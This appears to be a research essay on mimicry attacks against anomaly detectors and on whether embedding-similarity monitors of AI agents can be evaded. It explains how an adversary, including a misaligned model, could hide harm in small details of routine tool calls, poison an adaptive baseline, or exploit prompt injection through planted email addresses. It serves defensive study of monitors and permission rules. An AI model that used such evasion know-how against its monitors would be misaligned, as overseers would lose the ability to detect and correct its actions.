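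*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether each process, file or network connection behaves as expected for its identity. It identifies a process by its name, a file by its file name and a network connection by its port number. The detector learns embeddings that place nodes with the same identity close together, then stores each group's center and a radius that contains 98 percent of its normal members. It raises an alarm if a node lies outside the radius for its own identity or is closer to another identity's center.

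Suppose the web server nginx has its center at (1, 0) and the file-search tool find has its center at (0, 1). A process named nginx at (0.3, 0.9) is 0.32 from the center for find but 1.14 from its own. A detector that accepts anything close to some normal behavior would pass it because searching for files is normal on this machine, but ProvAgent flags it because nginx doesn't normally search for files. An attacker can therefore no longer evade detection by making one program behave like another.

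An attacker can still imitate the normal behavior of the program it has hijacked, or of similar programs. Yan and colleagues found that most of ProvAgent's false alarms involved programs with similar low-level activity. For example, the commands for moving a file and for pausing make nearly identical system calls. If ProvAgent can't reliably distinguish such programs even when nobody is trying to evade detection, an attacker may be able to substitute one for the other.

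False alarms are also the main drawback. On CADETS, ProvAgent found 19 malicious nodes and raised 1,941 false alarms, so about one alarm in 100 was correct. Yan and colleagues pass the alarms to a team of language-model agents, which investigate them for as little as $0.06 per day of logs.

### Training on altered graphs

In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed how the detector was trained instead of adding another kind of observation. They made altered copies of normal graphs by adding or removing nodes and edges and by swapping the features of similar nodes. They allowed only alterations that were possible on a real machine. For example, a file could not connect directly to a network address. They then trained MirGuard to give two altered copies of the same graph similar embeddings and unrelated graphs different ones. This was meant to keep small manipulations from changing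 a node's embedding much.

MirGuard held up better than three earlier node-level detectors, Threatrace, MAGIC and FLASH, in the hardest structural test. This test altered the graph at a rate of 50 percent, mainly by linking malicious nodes to harmless ones. MirGuard's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.972, while the others fell to between 0.745 and 0.828. MirGuard's F1 was 0.887, compared with 0.489 to 0.657 for the others.

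Some of these F1 figures can't be right. Sang and colleagues report a precision of 0.307 for Threatrace in this test, which limits its F1 to 2 × 0.307 / 1.307, or 0.47, even with perfect recall, but they report an F1 of 0.489. MAGIC's reported F1 is also higher than its precision allows. These discrepancies are small compared with MirGuard's lead, and the ranking by AUROC is the same.

A larger concern is that the test closely resembled the training. MirGuard learned to ignore added edges, added nodes and swapped features, and the attacks in the test made the same kinds of changes. Its alteration rate in training was also 50 percent. The test results show that the training worked as intended, but not how MirGuard would respond to a different kind of disguise.

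The scores are also hard to compare with ProvFusion's. For CADETS, Sang and colleagues used labels that mark 12,846 nodes as abnormal, while the ProvFusion study counted 68. MAGIC and FLASH both had an F1 of 0.97 on the broader labels before any attack, but their F1 was close to zero on the narrower ones because their false alarms vastly outnumbered the malicious nodes.

### Old attacks and new detectors

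Sang and colleagues found that modest changes seriously weakened Threatrace, MAGIC and FLASH. But *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* reports that a 2025 benchmark by Bilot, Jiang and colleagues found the same three detectors largely unaffected by the 2023 mimicry attack. The results probably differ because the 2023 attack aimed to make a whole graph look normal, while Sang and colleagues altered the malicious nodes and their immediate surroundings, which node-level detectors examine.

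A detector's resistance to one attack is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to another. In the 2023 study, a disguise made for one detector also often failed against another, although each detector could be evaded by a disguise made for it. If a disguise from that study fails against a new detector, the detector may be strong, or the disguise may not suit it.

The ProvFusion and ProvAgent tests both reused a 2023 attack that wasn't designed to evade these detectors. Yan and colleagues applied the released attack code to CADETS and report that ProvAgent's performance stayed stable. They explain that activity inconsistent with a program's identity makes the program look more suspicious. That is plausible, but the 2023 attackers had no reason to keep their additions consistent with a program's identity, because the detectors they faced didn't check it. An adaptive attacker would know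 about the check. ProvFusion acknowledges that the 2023 attack doesn't suit detectors of its kind and leaves adaptive attacks to future work. MirGuard was tested against new attacks, but Sang and colleagues describe no attempt to adjust them after seeing how MirGuard responded.

Node-level detectors have since been attacked too. In 2026, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban cut the recall of four of them, including Threatrace, MAGIC and FLASH, by an average of 59 percent in *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*.

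The 2004 call-stack study used a more demanding test than any of the three recent studies. Gao and colleagues searched for an attack that each version of each detector would accept, so a failed search meant that no accepted attack could achieve that goal. Such a search is much harder when a neural network defines what counts as normal, because there is no short list of allowed transitions to check. But it is possible to test an attack that adapts to the detector's scores, which would be more informative than another replay.

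Most provenance detectors also assume that the recorded evidence hasn't been tampered with, and none of these tests examine that assumption. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, checked 38 papers on these detectors and found that 28 either trust the evidence or leave tampering out of scope.

### What the attacker loses

| Change | What the attacker can no longer do | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
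| Arguments | Pass any value in a familiar call | Values that look normal |
| Call stacks | Follow paths the program never takes | Real paths, with forged addresses |
| Relations between arguments | Choose each argument separately | Harmful contents on a normal route |
| A second program | Copy behavior from another occasion | A flaw that both programs share |
| Single nodes and edges | Hide behind activity elsewhere | Changes close to the attack |
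| Root causes | Put many steps between an action and the break-in | An origin shared with normal activity |
| Identities | Borrow another program's habits | The hijacked program's own habits |
| Altered training graphs | Rely on the kinds of change used in training | Other kinds of change |

An attacker can recover some of these losses more easily than others. A return address describes where a call came from, and forging it doesn't change what the operating system then does. But an argument determines what the call does, so someone who wants to change the password file has to make a call that reaches that file, however ordinary the rest of the record looks. Detectors constrain a mimic most when they observe details like this, which the attacker can't falsify without giving up the goal.

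## How far does this record carry over to AI agents?

Mimicry defeated intrusion detectors when four things were true: some harmful behavior looked normal in the record, the attacker could influence that record, the attacker could predict what the detector would accept, and the attack still reached its goal after the attacker changed it to pass the detector. Wagner and Soto's condition is only that some record both achieves the goal and passes the detector, not that a particular attacker can find or produce it. Goyal and colleagues assumed that their attacker could, by sampling what was normal on the machine and adding activity freely.

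Of the four premises, the overlap between harmful and normal behavior is the best measured for AI agents, because researchers test text embeddings for many other purposes.

### How far a small change moves the vector

Changing one word or number can reverse what an instruction does. If the change barely alters the embedding, a similarity monitor will score the two versions almost the same, even when nobody has tried to disguise anything.

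Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured this for negation. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity and added an automatically negated version of each first sentence. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as more similar than a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 out of 1, and the ninth scored the two equally.

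The result was less extreme on the full dataset. Among pairs that people had rated above 0.8 for similarity, the models placed the first sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in 77 percent of cases. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52 percent. The models therefore treated a negated sentence roughly like one that shares the topic but differs in an important detail.

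In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of change on 29 models. They converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, altered one element and generated a new sentence from the result. Swapping roles, the change closest to swapping two names, turns "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". The models scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase in 21 percent of cases for swapped roles, 29 percent for negation and 31 percent for antonyms. The rate was only about 10 percent when the change removed a detail or replaced a word with a more general one.

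The models had more trouble with numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor held a 20 percent stake in one answer and 5 percent in the other. A model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Thirteen models averaged 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56 percent, and the best of them reached 74 percent on numbers such as 0.8.

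The encoder that Zavrak, Advani and Cordon use was among the thirteen, and it scored between 49 and 53 percent in every number format. However, the test required a model to represent that 20 is more than 15, which is harder than representing that a number has changed. An encoder could fail the test and still give the two answers noticeably different vectors.

Frias provides more direct evidence, from the production drift guard that approved every broken instruction. The guard rated a rewrite with a changed quantity as more suspicious than a faithful rewrite in only 16 percent of comparisons on one test set and 7 percent on the other. It did better on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, but its 43 and 44 percent were still close to guessing.

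### Wording or meaning?

These results do not show that embeddings ignore meaning. A negation keeps more of the original words than a paraphrase does, so a test that compares the two also measures how much the wording changed. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its words with the original, while a full rewrite shared about 6 percent. In Frias's test of this kind, every reversal scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. When the amount of shared wording was equal, the reversal moved the embedding further than the restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

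Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The best score on their combined accuracy measure was 0.97 for paraphrases that kept most of the original words and 0.80 for looser ones. A larger model related to the encoder in Zavrak's detector fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

The embedding therefore contains information about meaning, but differences in wording can obscure it. Whether a monitor can detect a harmful change depends on how far the change moves the vector compared with the ordinary variation around it. Suppose a changed recipient moves an email call by a cosine distance of 0.04. The call stands out if the agent's normal emails all lie within 0.01 of each other, but not if they differ by up to 0.13. Frias's drift guard was in the second situation. The similarities of faithful rewrites (0.869 to 0.993) overlapped with those of rewrites that broke the meaning (0.832 to 0.9997). Even with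 a threshold tuned on the test data, the guard's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two groups, was at most 0.58.

Long texts probably make the problem worse, because one decisive word is a smaller part of the text. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. This is only one example, however.

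Better encoders may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training encoders further on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model. Cao instead gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate negations from paraphrases, which significantly improved results on negation tasks. Cao uses these weights only for negation tasks and keeps the original embedding for others, but a monitor's designers can't know in advance whether the decisive change will be a negation, a number or a name.

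Frias tried two repairs on the drift guard's task. The first, switching to the encoder that had done best in the audit, left accuracy no better than guessing. The second took shared wording into account, with settings fitted on other examples. It reached 75 percent accuracy on the project's own test set for the guard but only 53 percent on a test set written separately, so an operator who tested it only on in-house examples would have thought it worked.

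### Does cosine similarity measure similarity?

A more basic objection is that the cosine of two learned vectors may be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear models of the kind used to recommend films or products. These models give each user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

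Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0.71. Now triple the first number in every item's vector and divide the first number in every user's vector by three. The changes cancel out in the dot product, so every prediction stays the same. But the items' vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, 0), and their similarity is 0.95. Rescaling in the opposite direction gives 0.32. Under one common training method, the data provide no basis for choosing among these values. Steck and colleagues derived an extreme case in which every item has a similarity of zero to every other item.

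A second common training method gave unique similarities, although Steck and colleagues left open whether those were the best ones. They expected deep networks to have similar or larger problems but did not test any.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that training causes the problem. If training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling generally breaks that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. The proof overlooks special cases such as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which can both keep their length under a rescaling that raises their similarity from 0 to 0.5. A large and varied collection of texts is unlikely to line up like this. Bouhsine's examples of models trained with this constraint include sentence-transformers, the family Zavrak's encoder belongs to.

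The reply is convincing for most monitors that embed text, but it shows only that the score is well defined. Bouhsine also writes that sentence-transformer scores reflect genuine semantic relationships. But the tests on negation and numbers, which included models from that family, show that a sentence and its opposite can still score as very similar even when the score is well defined.

The score's scale also depends on the encoder. For pairs that people rated as unrelated, most models in Cao's study gave similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while the E5 family ranged from 0.6 to 1. A threshold of 0.8 could therefore be strict for one encoder and lenient for another. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links the reliability of cosine similarity to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to cluster in a few directions. It also offers a simple check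 that operators can run on their own encoder.

### From sentences to tool calls

Most of these measurements used short English sentences, while a tool call is often a mixture of names, file paths, numbers and free text. Zavrak's results suggest that the weakness carries over, at least in part. The detector caught only 37 percent of attacks that changed only the arguments, and in a wider collection it performed worst on jailbreaks and misinformation.

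Harmful and normal behavior overlap most when the harm lies in one detail of an otherwise routine call, and much less when an attack needs a tool the agent never uses or an order of steps that makes no sense for its work. Wagner and Soto ran into the same limit when their first search failed because the attack script needed calls the server never made.

Whether an attacker can disguise an action and still achieve the goal also depends on which part of the action causes the harm. Attackers could disguise their activity from system-call detectors by adding harmless calls. An agent can also reword a request, and each wording has a slightly different vector. But changing the parts of a call that determine its effect often defeats the goal. An email can be reworded and still reach the attacker, but only if it goes to an address the attacker can read. An exact comparison would detect an unfamiliar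 address, whereas an embedding of the whole call may hardly change.

Agents' normal work also varies more than that of the programs in the early studies. A file-transfer server repeats a few operations, while an AI office assistant may answer customers in the morning and repair a spreadsheet in the afternoon. A monitor has to accept this whole range as normal, which leaves more room for harmful actions. The wider range may also make the exact limits of what the monitor accepts harder for an outsider to guess, but an attacker needs less precision to stay within them.

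### When the monitor knows the task

System-call detectors had no record of what a program had been asked to do at the time. An agent monitor often has the user's request, so it can flag an email sent during a task that only required reading a report, even if the agent sends emails every day. The attacker's actions then have to fit the current task as well as the agent's usual behavior. Comparing two programs that handled the same request restricted attackers in a similar way.

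The benefit depends on how specific the task is, since "deal with my inbox" rules out far fewer actions than "pay this invoice for $1,200". Even a specific task helps only if the monitor can detect departures from it. If the agent pays $12,000 for the invoice instead, the embedding of that payment may still be close to the embedding of the request.

### Which adversaries meet the conditions?

An outsider who plants text in a web page or email is in the weakest position, because the agent writes the tool calls and may ignore the text, follow only part of it or carry it out in an unexpected way. This resembles the sendmail attacks in which the program's own code made every call. If the monitor embeds tool responses, its input also includes the web page or email that contained the instruction, much as stide recorded mismatches during the break-in. The outsider's one advantage is that the agent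 will probably write a harmful call in its usual style without being asked to.

A compromised tool controls its own responses completely and can predict what normal calls to it look like. It can change a single value in a response, and embeddings represent such small but decisive changes poorly. Zavrak's detector caught 82 percent of attacks that changed only responses, but those attacks weren't designed to look normal. However, the tool can't control what the agent does with a false response.

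Comparing an agent's behavior with its task hardly constrains malicious users, because they write the task. Past behavior is a stronger reference, since these users know their own earlier sessions but usually not those of other users. A purpose profile like the one Copty and colleagues propose is also a stronger reference than the task.

A misaligned model comes closest to Wagner and Soto's attacker, because it chooses every call itself. It also knows the task, and the monitor learned much of what it treats as normal from the model's own behavior. Like the attackers in the provenance studies, the model may not need to know the detector's exact settings. Its main constraint is that its goal may require an action that would look unusual however the model worded it.

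| Adversary | Harm can look normal | Can influence the record | Can predict what is normal | Goal survives the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | If it lies in a detail of a routine call | Indirectly, through the agent | Poorly | Only if the agent complies |
| Compromised tool | If it lies in a detail of a response | Fully for its responses, indirectly for the rest | Well, for calls to that tool | If the agent acts on the false response |
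| Malicious user | Almost always, if the task is the reference | Strongly, by setting the task | Well, for their own sessions | Unless the agent refuses |
| Misaligned model | If it lies in a detail of a routine call | Almost fully | Well | If routine actions can achieve it |

These judgments combine measurements of embeddings with reasoning about what each adversary controls, and they depend on the particular monitor. There is little direct evidence on adaptive attackers against embedding-based agent monitors, since Advani and Zavrak tested fixed attacks and Narayanan and Nagaraj list adaptive ones as an open problem. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that recent models were more likely than earlier ones to evade a monitor that saw only their actions. However, the institute's research concerns language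 models that review an agent's behavior, not similarity monitors.

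## Why not narrow what counts as normal?

Narrowing what counts as normal leaves an attacker less room to mimic it. In the two-dimensional example, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 narrows the normal region from about 37 degrees on each side of (1, 0) to about 18. An attack with a similarity of 0.9, which used to pass, now raises an alarm, but so does every legitimate action that scores between 0.8 and 0.95.

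Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much attacks overlap with normal work. A stricter threshold for PAYL made the disguised attack larger but didn't stop it. For Frias's drift guard, any threshold strict enough to flag every broken instruction would also have flagged every faithful rewrite.

Sometimes no threshold can help. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a search for AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission. One test paired such an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script, used the same shell and made connections in the same pattern. The two differed only in the remote service they contacted. A rule based only on behavior must flag both or neither. The paper's detector told them apart by checking whether the address belonged to a provider of language models. According to the paper, whether a tool is authorized depends on identity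 and policy and can't be determined from its behavior.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even where a threshold does separate most attacks from most normal work, harmful actions are so rare that false alarms can swamp the true ones. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out with Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of actions that are harmful, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

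P(harmful | alarm) = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that logs 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so p, the fraction of records that come from intrusions, is 0.00002. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66 percent of alarms are correct. Cutting recall to 0.7 only lowers this to 58 percent. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only 2 percent of alarms are correct, even with perfect recall.

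The same calculation for an agent monitor, with 1,000,000 actions, ten of them harmful and a recall of 90 percent, gives:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

Catching the tenth harmful action would hardly change the last column. If a tighter threshold catches that action but doubles the number of false alarms, the monitor becomes less useful to the person reading its output.

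Nobody had tested how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so Axelsson turned to studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. By that standard, only a monitor near the bottom row of the table is usable.

The figures for p are assumptions, and the result also depends on whether the monitor scores actions or sessions. Suppose the million actions belong to 50,000 sessions of 20 actions each, and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different sessions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a monitor that scores sessions raises about 500 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for one that scores actions. But the detectors tested on agents have not reached 1 percent. At the 7 percent rate of Zavrak's best ensemble on RAS-Eval, the operator would get about 3,500 false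 alarms and nine true ones.

Some field data support this. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on 16.9 million alerts from corporate security teams, about 73,000 of which involved AI tools or agents. The article classes 94.1 percent of those 73,000 as noise, 5.8 percent as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 0.02 percent (about 15) as real attacks. Coding agents open shells, read stored credentials and download packages as part of legitimate work, which looks much like the early stages of a break-in.

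These were security alerts in general, not the output of similarity monitors, and a company that investigates alerts for customers sorted them. About one in 17 was correct if alerts about exposed agents count, and one in 5,000 if only alerts about attacks do.

### Why anomaly detectors stayed in the laboratory

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for networks, but few organizations relied on them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who had both worked on the network monitor Bro, asked why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). False alarms were one of several reasons they gave, and these reasons apply to AI agents to different degrees.

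They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector trains only on normal data and has to treat anything missing from that data as suspect. The same argument applies to agent monitors that learn only from normal runs, but not to supervised ones such as Zavrak's.

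Errors also do more harm in security than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very expensive. With agents, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes, but warns that a detector that interrupts users each time they build software would lose their trust within a day.

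This objection has weakened since 2010, because a language model can now do the first review cheaply, as it does in ProvAgent. Suppose a reviewer model discards 99 percent of the false alarms in the second row of the table and keeps all the true ones. A person would then have about ten false alarms and nine true ones to check, which is manageable, so the operator could use a tighter threshold. But the reviewer model receives only what the monitor flags, so it can't catch a disguised attack that the monitor misses.

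Sommer and Paxson called their third reason the semantic gap. A detector flags traffic as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful. This is easier to judge with agents, because their logs contain readable requests, file names and often the assigned task. An operator can't tell from the distance alone what the agent did, but can usually see it by opening the flagged step.

Normal network traffic also varies enormously from one hour to the next, though Sommer and Paxson noted that it is steadier when added up over longer periods. Agents' work probably varies at least as much, but averaging it over longer periods makes a single harmful step harder to detect.

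Their complaint about evaluation applies only partly to agents. Realistic network data was scarce because it contains private information. Researchers can produce as many agent trajectories as they like by running agents on invented tasks, but realistic data is still hard to get because the logs needed to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate are full of companies' emails and customer records. Artificial data can mislead badly, as Zavrak's comparison of random and task-disjoint splits showed.

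Sommer and Paxson took evasion seriously but ranked it below these other problems for most sites, because exploiting the specifics of a learned detector takes time and expertise, and many attackers have no need to do it. That reasoning is weakest for a misaligned model, which can predict much of the baseline without such effort.

### What security teams report

Companies that want to narrow the normal region first need to know what is normal for their agents, and many say they don't. The security firm Abnormal AI published a survey of security professionals in November 2026. In it, 46 percent said their organizations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents (Geller, 2026, *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*), while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot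 unusual AI agent behavior*).

The survey comes from a vendor that sells a remedy. A month earlier, the company had launched AI Agent Security, a product built on its behavioral monitoring platform, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products*. The survey also records only opinions, with no test of whether the confident teams detect anything. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 72 percent said they were better prepared to spot unusual behavior from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people, yet 76 percent kept baselines for people's sign-ins and only about half kept them for agents. This may be because respondents were thinking of service accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to profile than an agent.

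One respondent, a security chief, described AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where the team may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. Another, a healthcare security leader, described authorized users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A tight baseline would treat their return as suspicious. An agent can also choose steps that nobody specified and open systems that the person who assigned the task never uses. Pogorelec therefore concludes that a team may need to know the assignment and whose permissions the agent used before judging an action.

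### A baseline that moves

Normal behavior changes as companies give agents new tools, replace the underlying model and take on different work, so a fixed baseline will raise more false alarms each month. Operators therefore retrain the monitor on recent behavior. If nobody checks that behavior first, the monitor may also learn from an attacker's actions, and the normal region can shift until it includes the attack. In 2000, Axelsson listed this among the known problems of anomaly detection.

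*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far such a shift can go. The detector in the paper accepts anything within a distance r of the center of past examples and moves the center each time it accepts a new one. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the detector and its data completely, so its results are upper limits on what any attacker could achieve. It measures the shift D in radii, so D = 1 means the center has moved by r.

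If the detector starts with n examples and never forgets any, an attacker who contributes i examples can shift the center by at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The logarithm appears because each new example counts for less as the total grows. But the detector also becomes ever slower to follow legitimate change. If it keeps a fixed number n of examples instead, every new one counts equally and the ceiling is

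D = i/n

For n = 1,000, the least an attacker would have to contribute is:

| Shift of the center | Detector keeps everything | Detector keeps 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

A window of 100 examples would divide the numbers in the last column by ten. A baseline that adapts to new work more quickly can also be moved more quickly by an attacker. Kloft and Laskov also examined a detector that makes room by dropping the stored example most similar to the new one, which ought to preserve variety. The shift still grew linearly in their simulations, and it grew faster in data with more dimensions, of which text embeddings have hundreds.

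These ceilings assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. In practice normal examples keep arriving and pull the center back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the expected shift never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attacker continues. That is 0.05 radii for a share of 5 percent, 0.18 for 15 percent and 1 for half. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack, which lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the normal region. An attacker would have needed between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic to bring them inside. For one attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent, a simulated attempt failed with 14 percent and succeeded with 16.

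The formula has a gap, because a center that has moved may start to reject normal examples, which then no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov's safeguard is to watch the false-alarm rate. If it passes a limit α, the detector stops learning and returns to an earlier safe state. The ceiling then becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With a share of 5 percent and a limit of 0.5 percent, this gives 0.058 radii, barely more than before. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate with confidence.

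This protection is stronger than anything available against ordinary mimicry, but it requires a lot of an agent's operator. The operator needs a large set of runs known to be harmless, because in 500 such runs a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces half an alarm on average and a rate of 0.5 percent produces two and a half, which is too small a difference to act on. Legitimate new work also raises false alarms, so the rule would freeze the baseline just when the agent takes on that work, and somebody would have to decide whether to unfreeze it. Narayanan and Nagaraj's design relies on people from the start, since only certified runs enter its reference.

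The ceiling also protects much better against some adversaries than others. An outsider whose planted text reaches one run in a hundred can hardly move the center, but a misaligned model produces nearly all the behavior the monitor learns from, and the ceiling rises without limit as ν approaches 1. The bounds also apply only to detectors that measure distance from a single center, not to nearest-neighbor monitors or autoencoders. And an attack that already lies in the normal region can evade the monitor without moving the center.

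### One baseline for each job

A more promising way to narrow the normal region is to split it. For the agent with two routine jobs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), a single center between them must accept everything within 45 degrees on either side to let both jobs pass, so the normal region is 90 degrees wide. If each job has its own baseline with a threshold of 0.95, each region is only about 36 degrees wide, and only one applies at a time. The monitor can then flag an action that resembles neither job, or one from the second job that occurs during the first.

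Sommer and Paxson similarly advised designers to keep a detector's scope narrow. Varied training data made evasion less conspicuous in the provenance studies, and identity-bound detection stopped one program from evading detection by behaving like another. Among agent monitors, TraceAegis had a similar advantage because Liu and colleagues tested it on agents that each had one fixed job.

Splitting one baseline into many lets the monitor catch more harmful behavior for the same number of false alarms, but it does not by itself reduce false alarms. If 200 separate baselines each flag 0.1 percent of their normal actions, a million normal actions still produce about 1,000 false alarms.

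Giving each kind of task its own definition of normal leaves less data for each baseline. A company with 100,000 past runs and 200 kinds of task has an average of 500 runs for each kind, and far fewer for the rare ones. If a baseline raises no false alarms on n normal runs, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, or 0.6 percent for 500 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 normal runs of the same task with no false alarms.

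A small baseline is also easier to shift. Suppose one user accounts for 2 percent of a company's agent runs. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, that user can shift a baseline shared by the whole company by about 0.02 radii at most. In an identity baseline, built from that user's runs alone, the share is 100 percent and the formula sets no limit. The radius of an identity baseline is probably smaller, so a shift of one radius is a smaller change, but no other users' runs pull the center back. Identity baselines are therefore good at revealing that someone else has taken over an account, but they do little to restrain its owner.

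Per-role baselines avoid the worst of these problems. Pooling all the agents that handle invoices, for example, gives the monitor more examples and reduces each user's influence on the baseline. It also works for agents that exist for only 30 seconds, which have no history of their own but usually have a role. The monitor has to get the role or task from a source the adversary doesn't control, such as the system that launched the agent. If it infers the task from the user's request, a malicious user can control which baseline is used.

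New tasks remain the hardest case because they have no baseline. Even Zavrak's detectors, which were trained on labeled attacks, did worse on tasks absent from training. An operator can have a person review the first runs of every new task, which is slow, or fall back on the broad baseline for the role, which widens the normal region again where the monitor has the least data. An assistant that rarely repeats a task would need one of these options most of the time.

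Narrow baselines work best for agents that repeat a few jobs thousands of times. But when work is that regular, somebody can often list the recipients, folders and amounts it requires, and software can check those exactly.

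## Can rules on permissions and data flow stop what similarity misses?

An exact check can separate two tool calls that a similarity monitor scores almost the same. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the quarterly report to a colleague, Dana, at her work address. While collecting the figures, the agent reads an email in which an attacker has planted a false address for her. It could now make either of these calls:

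- send_email(to: dana@firm.example, attachment: quarterly report)
- send_email(to: dana@mail.example, attachment: quarterly report)

The calls share a tool, an attachment and most of an address, so their embeddings will probably be close together. But only the first address belongs to the company. The user supplied that address, while the second came from a stranger's email. Software can check whether an address belongs to the company and where it came from without measuring the calls' similarity.

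### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Here, one rule would allow send_email only when the recipient is dana@firm.example. The program checks the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. It would block the second call and return an error message. The agent could then still send the report to the right address.

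The condition on the recipient is essential. *ToolFence* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tools is too coarse, because a model allowed to use a payment tool can still fill in any recipient. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a defense that only filters tools stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced task completion more.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. At first it receives only the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Some tasks reveal what they need only later, so the model can propose new rules after a tool responds. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then compares the set of calls that the old rules allow, A(P), with the set that the new rules allow, A(P′):

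A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies new rules that are no broader than the old ones. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. A planted instruction might cause the model to propose a rule that allows an outside address, but the rule wouldn't take effect without approval.

But the solver does not check where an address came from. If the user had named Dana without giving her address, the first rules might allow any recipient. A false address from a lookup could then enter a narrower rule automatically.

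Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, where attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios, it cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. They report that agents completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as they did without Progent.

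In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a careful reviewer checked the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates needed approval. Three kinds of attack designed to target Progent raised the success rate only slightly.

Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench happened because the attack tools' names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model wrote rules that allowed them. Resemblance can therefore still help an attacker when a language model writes the rules. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate to zero.

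*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results. It adapted Progent and CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, to shell commands and tested each on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither clearly reduced attack success. Progent also cut task completion by 64 to 75 percent, relative to no defense, on three of the four models measured. One likely reason is that a shell command is a single piece of text that can read, send or delete a file, so a rule has no separate recipient field to check. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations.

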